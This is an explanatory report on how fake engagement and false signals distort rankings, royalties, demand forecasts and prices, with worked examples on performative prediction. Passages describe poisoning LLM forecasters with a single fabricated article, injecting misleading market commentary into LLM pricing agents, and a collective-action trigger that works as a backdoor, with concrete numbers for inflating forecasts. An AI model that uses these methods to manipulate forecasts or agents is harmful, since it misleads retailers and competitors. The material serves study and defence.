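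Deleting the posts hid most of the evidence. Anyone who clicked on the trend would find only posts from people who had seen the topic on the list and begun to discuss it, and moderators had little to review. Many of the accounts stayed active and took part in further attacks. Some had been compromised and belonged to real people, so suspending them would have punished the victims.

The researchers recognised the attacks by the bots' unusual behaviour, especially bursts of posts followed by mass deletion. This method could miss groups that left their posts in place, because they would look much more like ordinary campaigns, so the 20% figure is a minimum for that period. It is weak evidence about X in late 2026, which has a different owner and different ranking code, but any service that counts posts as they arrive and never subtracts deleted ones has the same weakness.

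### Coordinated blocking and reporting

People can also use engagement to bury someone else's posts. One such method entered CVE, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, in April 2023, days after Twitter first published its code. *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes groups of accounts that agreed to unfollow, mute, block and report a target, which lowered the target's reputation score in Twitter's recommendation system. According to the entry, people had used the method in March and April 2023, and its severity is high, at 7.5 out of 10. The entry gives no figures for how many accounts took part or how much reach the targets lost.

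NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, the US government's record of the same entry, includes Twitter's reply. The company did not dispute that blocks and reports lower an account's ranking, but called this "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". That position has some merit, because a platform that ignored blocks and reports would keep recommending people whom many users dislike. But a reputation score applies to the whole account, so a few hundred hostile users could reduce its reach among people who had never objected to it.

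The 2026 code is less open to this. X predicts each viewer's reaction separately, and a block mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the one who blocked. A political group that blocks an opponent would therefore reduce the opponent's reach mainly among the group's own sympathisers, who were unlikely to want those posts anyway. According to Antipov, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person reacting, so people who follow a link from a group chat to report a post should have much less effect.

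Attackers could still get around both limits by running accounts that follow the target and share its audience's tastes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports might also work through moderation or other systems outside the published formula. A moderation label can remove a post from the feeds of people who don't follow the author, whatever its score. X applies fewer of these checks when the viewer follows the author, so a wrongly labelled account could stop reaching new readers while still hearing from its usual ones, and its owner might blame bad luck.

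### Fake listeners

On music services, fake engagement can pay without influencing anyone. Many services put subscription money into a pool and divide it according to each rights holder's share of all plays:

payment = royalty pool × (plays of the owner's tracks / all plays)

Someone who uploads songs and has bots play them takes a share of the royalty pool from other musicians. The fraudster doesn't need any human listeners, and doesn't need to hold stock as the promoters of small companies do.

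In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to stream his songs and collecting over $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, Smith calculated in 2017 that 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent per play, that came to about $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. A single song with so many plays from so few accounts would have attracted attention, but the same plays spread over 10,000 songs come to only about 66 per song a day. Smith therefore needed a large catalogue, which prosecutors say he built by using AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs.

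Software can now produce far more of these catalogues. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays, and in 2025 up to 85% of their plays were fraudulent. If that share still held, fraudulent plays of AI-made music would be about 1% to 2.5% of all plays on Deezer, including those by bots. The 85% figure covers only the fraud that Deezer detected, and "up to" suggests that the share was lower for much of the year.

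Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Without that rule, fake plays of these tracks could also distort recommendations, because recommenders learn from which tracks are played together, and a bot can play an unknown track between two hits. The rule also excludes AI-generated tracks that have real listeners, and it does not address bots that play music by human performers.

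### When users coordinate openly

Real users can coordinate to change what a system learns from their data, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues set out its theory in 2023, in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their main example, freelancers add an unusual character to their résumés, along with a skill they want the platform's software to associate with it. If enough of them do so, the trained model assigns that skill to any résumé containing the character.

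They worked out how large the group must be. For a model that makes the best possible predictions from its training data:

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly that other data ties the signal to a different answer. Suppose the group supplies 1% of the data and Δ is 1, the worst case. If one in a thousand other résumés already contains the character, the group is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time. If one in a hundred does, the guarantee falls to 1%.

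A small group should therefore choose a signal that hardly anybody else uses. Hardt and colleagues tested the theory in more than 2,000 training runs of a language model on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing platform, and the results closely matched the theory's predictions. The method is also mathematically a backdoor, with the odd character as its trigger.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) examines how fans can promote a little-known artist by adding one of the artist's songs to playlists they already own, so that a recommender that learns from playlists suggests it to other listeners. The study used a model released by a large streaming service to compare ways of choosing the song's position in a playlist. According to the version reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), groups that controlled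 less than 0.01% of the training data got their song recommended up to 40 times as often as other songs that appeared about as often in the data. The gain therefore came from where the fans put the song, not just from how many playlists included it.

Fans who promote a song by adding it to their playlists rely on two features of recommendation systems. Most songs appear in few playlists, so a handful of playlists can determine what the model learns about them. If a song appears in only 20 playlists and the fans own five of those, they can make their favourite follow it a quarter of the time. After a song that appears in 50,000 playlists, the same five insertions would make it follow one time in 10,000. Recommendation lists also have a cut-off. A song just below it gets no recommendations from that list, while a slightly higher rank can get it many, so fans do better to concentrate their efforts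 than to scatter the song everywhere.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that the model still recommended other songs about as often as before, and that the recommendations the artist gained would otherwise have gone to many different artists. They conclude that such strategies can be effective "while not necessarily being adversarial". This fairly describes one group's effect on other musicians, but it is harder to say whether listeners benefit, because nobody in the experiment listened to the recommended song. If real listeners skipped it, the fans would have made the service slightly worse. If thousands of fan clubs used the same strategy, they would compete for the same few places, and musicians without organised fans would probably lose the most.

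A ranking system can't easily distinguish these fans from Smith's bots. Both create patterns of listening designed to influence software, and a filter that looks for coordination would catch both. The clearest difference is that each fan playlist belongs to a real person who chose to include the song, whereas a thousand bot accounts make the audience look larger than it is. That difference can disappear if a record company pays the fans. Their playlists then resemble the secretly paid articles about small companies, which were written by real people who hid their reason for writing.

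Being open about a campaign helps, because the platform and other users can object, but it doesn't make every campaign acceptable. The people who muted and reported accounts on Twitter in 2023 may have been real, sincere and open, but they were trying to silence someone, unlike the fans, who wanted an artist to be heard. Who is harmed seems to matter more here than whether people coordinated. The fans' campaign took a little from each of many other artists, but a blocking campaign puts the whole loss on one person, who may not know it is happening.

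Supporters of collective action also point to the imbalance of power. Platforms change their weights whenever they like, as X did repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, while an individual musician or freelancer has almost no say in how a model treats them. Acting together gives them some influence. But anyone with a grievance can make the same argument, including a shareholder who believes the market undervalues Halden Toys. If the shareholder's friends post their honest opinions under their own names, they are doing roughly what the fans did. Claiming that shops have sold out of Robin when the shelves are full is spreading a false report, even from real accounts.

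## False popularity signals and demand forecasts

A false report that shops have sold out of Robin can mislead the shops as well as their customers. Retailers and manufacturers often order months before they sell, and some use social media to estimate demand. If software turns that estimate straight into an order, fake enthusiasm can leave a retailer with more toys than it can sell.

### What social media adds to a forecast

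A sales forecast usually starts from past sales, prices, promotions and the time of year. Forecasters can also use social data. The volume of posts, searches and likes suggests how many people have heard of a product, and review ratings and sentiment scores suggest whether they like it. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025), which reviews earlier research, emphasises attention, because people who see others discussing a product become aware of it and some buy it.

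In *The Operational Value of Social Media Information*, Cui, Gallino and colleagues (2018) measured how much public Facebook data improved forecasts of daily sales at an online clothes retailer. Adding the data to the retailer's records of sales, advertising and promotions reduced their best model's average error from 7.21% to 5.73%.

The retailer's own forecasts were off by 11.97%, so about three quarters of the improvement on them came from better use of the company's own records and only a quarter from Facebook data.

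Later research found that social data also improves forecasts made much further ahead. *The Value of Social Media Data in Fashion Forecasting* (2023) used Twitter posts and Google searches to predict which colours and jeans fits would sell at three multinational retailers, months before the season. Errors were 24% to 57% smaller than with the retailers' current practice. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of social media data, because the new models may also have made better use of other data. Measured the same way, the improvement at Cui and colleagues' retailer would be 52%. *Unveiling the power of social networks in demand prediction* found that likes, comments and shares on a fast-fashion retailer's Facebook page improved forecasts for sneakers sold in two colours.

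Anyone can add to most of this data, and the more weight a model gives to likes, the more its forecast changes when somebody buys likes. Forecasts based on this data can also be wrong without an attacker. Google once used searches to track flu, and its model predicted twice the real number of cases. *Cutting through Complexity* (2025) repeats a later diagnosis that the model was partly detecting winter rather than flu. Searches for "robin" might similarly rise every spring because of the birds.

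### What a wrong order costs

Suppose a shop buys a toy called Robin for $4, sells it for $10 and can sell leftovers for $1 each after the season. It can order only once. Demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 toys and a standard deviation of 100.

Each missed sale costs the shop 10 − 4 = $6 in lost profit, and each leftover toy costs it 4 − 1 = $3. It should keep adding toys to the order until the chance that demand will be no higher than the order reaches:

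6 / (6 + 3) = 2/3

For a normal distribution, that point lies 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is about 1,043 toys. Even this order will rarely match demand exactly. The table shows the expected cost of the mismatch and what happens if somebody shifts the forecast by 200 toys.

| Forecast | Order | Expected leftovers | Expected missed sales | Expected mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
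| 1,000 (correct) | 1,043 | 65.1 | 22.0 | $327 |
| 1,200 (inflated) | 1,243 | 243.3 | 0.2 | $731 |
| 800 (lowered) | 843 | 2.5 | 159.4 | $964 |

The inflated forecast costs the shop an extra $404 and the lowered one an extra $637. The lowered forecast does more harm because a missed sale costs twice as much as a leftover toy. Its extra cost is less than double that of the inflated forecast because the shop normally orders 43 more toys than it expects to sell. These spare toys cover part of the shortfall when the forecast is too low and add to the surplus when it is too high.

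With a thinner profit margin, the inflated forecast becomes the more costly of the two. If the shop paid $8 for each toy, a missed sale would cost it $2 and a leftover toy would cost it $7. The mismatch cost would then be about $912 with the inflated forecast and $554 with the lowered one.

Inflating the forecast is also easier than lowering it for someone with fake accounts. In the earlier example, each doubling of Robin's weekly mentions raised the forecast by 10%. Raising it from 1,000 to 1,200 would take about 1,380 fake mentions on top of the 500 genuine ones. At one mention per account, the ready-made accounts would cost about €18 on X. Lowering the forecast to 800 would require mentions to fall to about 100, but fake posts can only add mentions. An attacker could post bad reviews instead, if the model uses them.

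Halden Toys has the clearest reason to inflate the forecast, because it would sell the shop 200 more toys for $800. A rival shop would prefer a shortage, since it could serve the customers who found empty shelves. The targeted shop might not notice how large the shortage was, because its sales records would leave out the toys it could have sold after running out.

All these costs depend on the shop being able to order only once. If it reordered every week, it could sell most of the surplus later and would mainly pay for storage. Fashion retailers are closer to the example, because they order early and styles go out of date.

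### How a false order grows

A false signal can do more damage at the factory than at the shop. Suppose the shop, its wholesaler and the factory each keep one week's expected demand in stock, and each expects next week's demand to equal the latest orders it received. The shop bases its forecast on social media instead. Ignoring delivery times, each of them follows the same rule:

order = this week's demand + (new forecast − old forecast)

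Customers buy 1,000 toys every week. In week 2, fake mentions raise the shop's forecast to 1,200, and in week 3 the forecast returns to normal.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 0 |

An error of 200 toys at the shop becomes 800 at the factory. The wholesaler orders the shop's extra 200 and another 200 for its own stock, and the factory makes the wholesaler's extra 400 and another 400 for its own stock. In week 3 the factory's production figure under the rule is −600, so it stops production and still has 600 toys too many. This growth in the swings from customer to factory is called the bullwhip effect, because a small movement of a whip's handle makes its tip move much further.

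Companies can reduce the effect by averaging several weeks of orders before they react. The shop could also share its till records, which would show the factory that customers were still buying 1,000 toys. But if the factory read the same social media feed, the fake mentions would seem to confirm the shop's larger order.

Language models may make the problem worse. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) put them in charge of a simulated supply chain with four stages and a port. The design comes from the beer game, a classroom exercise in which each player runs one stage of a chain. As a storm approached, the agents received warnings that the port might close.

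The language-model agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a simple rule that held just enough stock to cover the expected shortage. Most also stocked up at the shop and wholesaler, which the port did not supply directly. The warnings of a port closure raised the average cost of every chain run by language models but lowered the cost of the best comparison policy. The agents saved no measurable amount even when the port did close.

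These warnings were honest, though uncertain. A planted rumour of a shortage might set off the same hoarding, but Joo and colleagues did not test one. Other researchers study how such agents order under normal uncertainty. *AIM-Bench* (2025) tests them for decision biases in problems ranging from a single order like the shop's to whole supply networks. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), agents in a disrupted supply chain share a message board. Its creators plan a version without the board to distinguish useful information sharing from side deals that harm customers.

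### Simulated attacks on forecasts

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate attack on an automated demand planner. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a retailer may mistake the effects of an attack for an ordinary bad forecast and has little reason to disclose an attack it detects. For now, the evidence comes from experiments, most of which don't involve social media.

In *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, an attacker falsified the sales records of a supermarket that chose its weekend stock from the product's price, cost and resale value, as in the Robin example. The version of the attack that escaped the alarm gradually lowered the recorded weekend sales, which cut the best order from 136 units to 116. That is a cut of about 15%, although the paper describes the goal as at least 20%.

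Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a fake popularity signal. An advertiser had to decide whether to buy an advertisement on a web page for 100. The advertisement would earn 0.95 per visitor, so it was worth buying if the forecast exceeded about 105 visitors. Without fake visits, the forecast was around 80. The attacker could only add visits, and only during the last 20 of 500 periods, but a small number of fake visits pushed the forecast past 105 without triggering the alarm. The attack worked partly because the model projected recent growth 50 periods ahead, which magnified a slight upward trend.

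That attacker knew the forecasting model, the alarm and all the genuine data, as an employee might. Someone outside the company could buy the same visits but would have to guess how many to add and when.

Researchers have done similar work on electricity, where forecasts determine how much power suppliers prepare. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), changing the temperature data by a few degrees Fahrenheit distorted demand forecasts. Attacks that lowered the forecast usually caused larger errors than attacks that raised it. *INTARG* (2026) alters the data at only a few moments when the model is confident, instead of altering the whole history. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines price forecasts that factories use to decide when to consume power. Larger alterations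 caused larger errors in these forecasts but were easier to notice.

A company is easier to manipulate if it asks a language model to search the news before forecasting demand. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested one false article against recent models from five companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Placing it among the articles the model read reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. A genuine article in the same place changed forecasts a third as often.

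Two leading commercial forecasting systems, rebuilt from published descriptions, also searched an archive containing the false article. On questions about economic releases, the systems found the article in 89% and 83% of runs, and reversed 46% and 57% of the opposing forecasts. Some of these changes were probably due to chance. On stock market questions, a simpler system found the article in only 17% of runs but reversed 33% of opposing forecasts.

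None of the questions concerned a shop's sales. Average accuracy barely changed, because the attacker's chosen direction was sometimes right. A retailer might notice the attack sooner, since forecasts that are too high week after week leave unsold stock.

### Pricing agents and market commentary

The same beliefs about demand also affect prices. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market with two or three sellers. Each product cost $1 to supply. In each of 300 rounds, the agents received recent prices and their own profits, then chose a new price.

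One seller could edit the market information that a rival's agent received, without giving the agent any instructions. The edits changed how prices were written, reordered the sellers or added a sentence of commentary, such as a claim that the market was stagnating. The demand formula never changed, and the agents already had its parameters, so the commentary gave them no useful information.

Lee and Park measured the result with an index:

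index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn when each sets its best price given the others' prices. The index is 0 at that level and 1 if the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist would. With the study's demand formula and two sellers, it is about −1.95 when they break even, and any lower value means they are losing money.

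| Model, two sellers | No attack | Told that the market is stagnating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | -0.15 | -3.84 |
| Llama-8B | -1.19 | -3.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | -1.95 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | -1.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | -0.41 |

The sentence almost eliminated profits with the two GPT models. Llama-8B's result matched what two sellers would get by charging about 54 cents for their $1 product. Neutral sentences had much smaller effects, so the agents were responding to the commentary's content.

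Formatting and order had less consistent effects. Writing prices as words lowered GPT-4o-mini's index to −0.24 but left GPT-4o's almost unchanged. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since Llama-8B's index without an attack was −1.19 in the main experiment but +0.79 in a later set of runs, a gap larger than most of the formatting effects. Larger models were not reliably safer.

The attack would be a poor way to make money, because the attacker's profits collapsed along with the target's. When the target cut its price, the attacker cut its own by 83% to 99% as much, which benefited customers. A seller with more cash than its rival might accept this to drive the rival out of business, but the simulation does not cover bankruptcy.

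Lee and Park don't show that anyone does this in a real market. The attacker would need influence over a service that supplies price data or commentary, which an ordinary social media account doesn't provide. However, fake complaints about falling demand could reach an agent that reads summaries of posts. Ignoring all such commentary would be a mistake, since real demand does change and posts may show it early.

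### Fake discounts and a city's electricity

Fake messages can also change demand itself. In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020) studied a false offer of half-price electricity from 8 to 10 p.m., when demand is already high. If enough people charged their cars or ran their washing machines during those hours, power lines might overload and switch off. The attacker would not need access to any of the grid's computers.

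They showed such a message to 5,124 people recruited online and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message to friends. The message came from either a stranger or a friend, with or without a link. Because people might exaggerate, the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities in several ways. Under the most generous conversion, a rating of 5 meant a 50% chance of acting, and under the strictest, 12.5%.

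They then simulated social networks of a million people in which recipients could pass the message on once, to one, two or three friends. If the attacker first reached 30% of the population, between 9.4% and 26.8% of people shifted their electricity use. Leaving out the link always increased the response.

Finally, they applied these rates to a model of Greater London's grid. With electric cars at 15% adoption and the grid heavily loaded, 5.6% of residents lost power at the lowest rate and everyone did at the highest. The result depends heavily on spare capacity. With electric car adoption at 20% and 17% of people responding, 35.4% of customers lost power if lines could carry 10% more than their normal peak, 5.9% if they could carry 15% more, and 1.4% if they could carry 20% more.

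The total blackout therefore requires a heavily loaded grid, a message that reaches nearly a third of the city, and people who do roughly what they say they would. The survey can't establish the last condition, because respondents didn't have to change their evening plans. The grid model is better evidence that a modest, simultaneous change in behaviour can matter when there is little spare capacity.

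A bot filter on the electricity company's forecast would not help, because the extra demand would be real. The same applies to panic buying. In November 2026 an X account shared a fake Trump post urging Americans to store 90 days of food and withdraw their cash, according to Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post on Truth Social Urging People to 'Stock Up'* (2026). The fact-check mentions no effect on sales. If people had obeyed, shops' own sales records would have shown a real surge, then weeks of low sales while households used up their supplies.

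### The Cracker Barrel logo

People often cite the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel as an example of a company misled by bots. On 19 August 2025 it introduced a simpler logo without the old man leaning on a barrel. Critics on X called the change "woke" and demanded a boycott. A week later the company restored the old logo.

PeakMetrics, a company that monitors online conversations, examined 52,000 X posts from the first 24 hours and found signs of automation in 44.5% of them. Among posts calling for a boycott, the figure was 49%, and 70% of the boycott posts used identical wording. Of the more than two million posts over the whole period to 5 September, about 24% were suspicious.

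These figures are estimates by a firm that sells protection against the problem, and people also copy slogans from one another. Even if the figures are right, roughly 1.5 million posts showed no sign of automation. Gizmodo's headline, *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*, is stronger than the analysis supports. PeakMetrics concluded that bots exaggerated the scale of the dissatisfaction but did not start it, and that well-known activist accounts run by people spread the complaint first. It found no evidence that a foreign government was involved.

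It is harder to establish whether the bots changed the company's decision. According to PeakMetrics, the controversy had reached peak visibility by 21 August, but Cracker Barrel kept the new logo for another five days. Fox Business' *Cracker Barrel tight lipped as logo switch incites backlash* reports that on 26 August President Trump urged the company to bring back the old logo and called the customer response "the ultimate Poll". The company dropped the new logo that evening. Its statement thanked guests for "sharing your voices", according to Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025). Bots may have helped the story reach Trump and the news, but the company had other reasons to reverse course.

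One was its share price, which had slumped. IBTimes UK's *Cracker Barrel CEO Finally Reveals Why They Updated the Logo* reports a 16% fall before the reversal. According to Fortune (2025), the shares rose 8% the day after the reversal and closed above their level from before the announcement, so they were down by at most about 8% at the previous close. The 16% figure, if correct, can therefore only describe a low point.

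The customers' objections were real enough to affect sales. Durbin (2026) reports in *Cracker Barrel CEO steps down nearly a year after logo change* that restaurant sales at existing locations fell 5% that autumn and 7% in the quarter to 30 January 2026. The lost sales came from real customers, though bots may have persuaded some of them to eat elsewhere. The logo can't explain the whole fall, because many customers also disliked the redesigned restaurants, and the chain had been struggling for years.

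Chief executive Julie Masino later said that the company's data had not shown "the way that people see themselves in the logo", according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Cracker Barrel saved itself* (2026). This suggests that the company's research before the launch had missed a genuine attachment to the logo. None of these reports mentions an automated system, and executives are the ones who choose a logo.

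If the chain had used the posts to forecast how much food to buy, the bots might have done little harm, because the angry posts would have led it to expect lower sales, and sales did fall. But a model that counted every post might have predicted a much larger drop than 5% and left restaurants short of food.

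## Forecasts that change what they predict

A shop that expects Robin toys to sell well orders more of them and puts them on a better shelf. More customers then see and buy them, so the forecast causes some of the sales it predicted. This effect of a prediction on its own outcome is called performative feedback. Economists have discussed related ideas since Oskar Morgenstern wrote about economic forecasting in 1928, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026).

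When a forecast can change what it predicts, a false signal can lead to real sales, and no bot filter would remove those sales from the data for the next forecast.

### A forecast that feeds itself

Suppose the shop forecasts θ toys a week, and average demand for Robin is:

average demand = a + εθ

Here a is the demand that doesn't depend on the forecast, and ε is the number of extra toys customers want for each toy added to the forecast. If a = 100 and ε = 0.5, a forecast of 100 produces demand of 150. The shop retrains its model every week on the latest demand, so the next week it forecasts 150, which produces demand of 175. The week after, it forecasts 175, which produces demand of 187.5. The forecasts approach 200, which produces demand of 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 200. In general, the stable forecast is a/(1 − ε).

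Now suppose the shop measures demand by counting online reservations, and somebody makes 20 that they will never collect. The shop records 220 reservations and forecasts 220 for the next week, which produces real demand of 210. The next two forecasts are 210 and 205, so the error halves each week, from 20 to 10 to 5, even if nobody discovers the fakes. By the time the error has gone, the shop has forecast 40 toys too many, and real customers have wanted 20 toys that they would otherwise have ignored.

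The error doesn't fade if the attacker adds 10 false reservations before every retraining.

| Forecast | 20 false reservations, once | 10 false reservations, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 200 | 200 |
| After 1 retraining | 220 | 210 |
| After 2 | 210 | 215 |
| After 3 | 205 | 217.5 |
| After 4 | 202.5 | 218.75 |
| In the long run | 200 | 220 |

When the forecast is 220, the shop receives 210 genuine reservations and 10 false ones. The forecast matches the record, so checking forecast errors would reveal nothing wrong. The attacker's 10 reservations have moved the stable point by 10/(1 − ε) = 20.

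Hardt shows that a firm can work out ε from three forecasts in a row. After the single attack, the forecast falls by 10 and then by 5, so ε is 5/10, and a is 210 − 0.5 × 220 = 100. The firm could then go straight to the stable forecast of 200. But under the repeated attack, the same calculation gives a = 110 and doesn't reveal that 10 of it is fake. The method also assumes that nothing else changes between retrainings, and in a real shop, normal variation in weekly sales could easily hide changes of 5 or 10 toys.

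### When an empty shelf confirms a low forecast

Shops often record sales rather than demand, and they can't sell more than they have:

recorded sales = the smaller of demand and stock

Suppose bad reviews, real or fake, lower the forecast to 150, and the shop stocks exactly that many toys. Customers want 175, but the shop can sell and record only 150. The forecast therefore looks accurate, and the shop repeats it. The same would happen at 120 or 180, because any forecast below 200 caps sales at the number forecast. An attacker who lowers the forecast once can therefore do lasting damage, whereas the effect of the 20 false reservations wore off without intervention.

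Extra stock lets the forecast recover. If the shop always orders 4% more than it forecasts, the forecast climbs from 150 to 156 and then 162. After seven retrainings, it is still about five toys short of 200. If the shop had recorded all the demand, the forecast would be less than one toy short by then.

In *FreshRetailNet-50K*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in fresh food retail. If a shop sells out of strawberries at 11 a.m., it may record 100 sales when customers wanted 200, and a model trained on that record will keep ordering too few. They published hourly sales and stock data from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities, covering March to June 2024. Restocking at 6 a.m. usually brought the stockout rate below 2%, but the rate had reached 26% by 8 p.m., so evening sales were a particularly poor guide to demand.

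The researchers used software to estimate the sales lost while a product was out of stock, based on sales from the hours when it was available, along with discounts, weather and the calendar. Forecasts trained on the raw sales underestimated demand by 7.37%, and the correction reduced this error to almost zero. Nobody knows what customers would have bought if an out-of-stock product had been available, so the researchers tested the estimates by hiding sales from hours when products were in stock.

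Such a correction would be too large if disappointed customers had gone elsewhere. The simulated customers in *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a test environment for ordering software, lose goodwill quickly after a shortage and regain it slowly. A low forecast then reduces real demand as well as recorded sales. The environment takes this behaviour from inventory theory rather than from measurements in shops.

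A successful forecast can also leave a misleading record. If the shop foresees a shortage and restocks early, sales stay level, and a later model may treat demand for Robin as naturally steady. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) proposes that firms store each sales figure with the forecast, the ordering rule and the order that preceded it. The paper acknowledges that such a log can't show what sales would have been without the order. To estimate that, a firm must make further assumptions or deliberately vary its orders, for example between similar shops.

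### The general theory

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning from a single forecast to models of any kind. In their notation, θ stands for all of a model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appears once people use the model. A single observation from that distribution is z. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), is the penalty for the model's error on z, for instance the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that it helps to create:

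PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data it produces, which means that retraining returns the same model:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ_PS)

The test for stability compares models on the same fixed data, while the test for optimality judges each model on the data it would produce. In the shop's case, both tests give a forecast of 200, as long as the forecast changes average demand but not how widely demand varies.

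Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two can differ. The same formulas could describe a website that predicts whether each visitor will buy Robin. Let x be +1 for parents and −1 for everyone else:

chance of buying = ½ + μx + εθx

prediction = ½ + θx

Parents are more likely to buy by an amount μ, regardless of what the site predicts. The term εθx arises because the site shows the toy more prominently to people it expects to buy. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable model correctly predicts that 63.3% of parents will buy. The optimal model predicts 70%, but only 65% buy.

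The optimal model is less truthful but has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.230 against 0.232. Its exaggerated predictions make parents more likely to buy and everyone else less likely, so both groups become easier to predict. A company that minimised performative risk would therefore have a reason to steer its customers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that truthful predictions are not always desirable either. For example, the forecast of 150 matched the sales record exactly, but it emptied the shelf.

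Whether retraining settles down depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The right side contains the distance between the parameters of two models. The left side is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the observations would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The second number, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. The third, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.

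Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if:

ε < γ/β

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so a factor below 1 moves them closer together. For the shop's squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε = 0.5 the factor is 0.5, which is why the error halved each week. The theorem guarantees that an error of 20 falls below 1 within six retrainings, and in the example it takes five.

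The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This doesn't hold for a shop, because demand changes every Christmas and customers may take weeks to respond to a better display. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) deals with the delay by first predicting how people will respond to the current situation and then using that prediction to forecast the outcome.

### Strong feedback and several stable points

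When ε reaches 1 in the linear example, each extra toy in the forecast creates demand for one more toy. The forecast then rises by 100 a week and has no stable point. A single false boost of 20 makes every later forecast 20 higher than it would have been. At ε = 1.1, the boost grows to 22 and then 24.2. In practice, the number of customers would eventually limit the growth, so a straight line can describe only part of the process.

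Hardt proves that retraining can still converge under strong feedback if the developer adds a penalty that pulls forecasts towards zero. With a penalty of strength δ, the next forecast is:

new forecast = (a + εθ)/(1 + δ)

For a = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.5, the forecast settles at 200, and each retraining removes a third of any remaining error. But demand at that forecast is 300, so a shop that ordered 200 toys would run out.

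Ranking is easier because only the order of the scores matters, not their size. Hardt shows that rescaling the scores after each retraining can control even very strong positive feedback. If clicks depend 90% on display and 10% on quality, the ranking still eventually approaches one based on quality. By his measure, the distortion shrinks by at least 10% with each retraining, so it halves within about seven.

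This is reassuring about a single burst of fake likes, but not about a steady supply. Hardt's proof applies to any part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, which includes both quality and fake likes that arrive in every round. The ranking would therefore converge to a mixture of the two. His result for rankings also assumes that responses grow in proportion to scores, which rules out sudden jumps.

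Jumps are common in practice because many decisions depend on a threshold, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Suppose the shop places an emergency order whenever its model predicts a shortage. The order prevents the shortage, so the retrained model predicts none. The shop then places no order and runs out, and the two outcomes keep alternating. Neither prediction is correct, because each causes the opposite outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) solves a similar problem by making a separate forecast for each action. The shop's model would predict a shortage without the order and none with it, and both predictions would be right.

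A threshold can also create two stable forecasts. Suppose the shop puts Robin in the window whenever the forecast is at least 300, and the window display adds 100 to demand. Below 300, the old formula applies and the stable forecast is 200. At 300 or above, demand is 200 + 0.5θ and the stable forecast is 400. The table shows what happens after a single batch of false reservations.

| Forecast | 90 false reservations | 100 false reservations |
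|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 200 | 200 |
| After 1 retraining | 290 | 300 |
| After 2 | 245 | 350 |
| After 3 | 222.5 | 375 |
| After 4 | 211.25 | 387.5 |
| In the long run | 200 | 400 |

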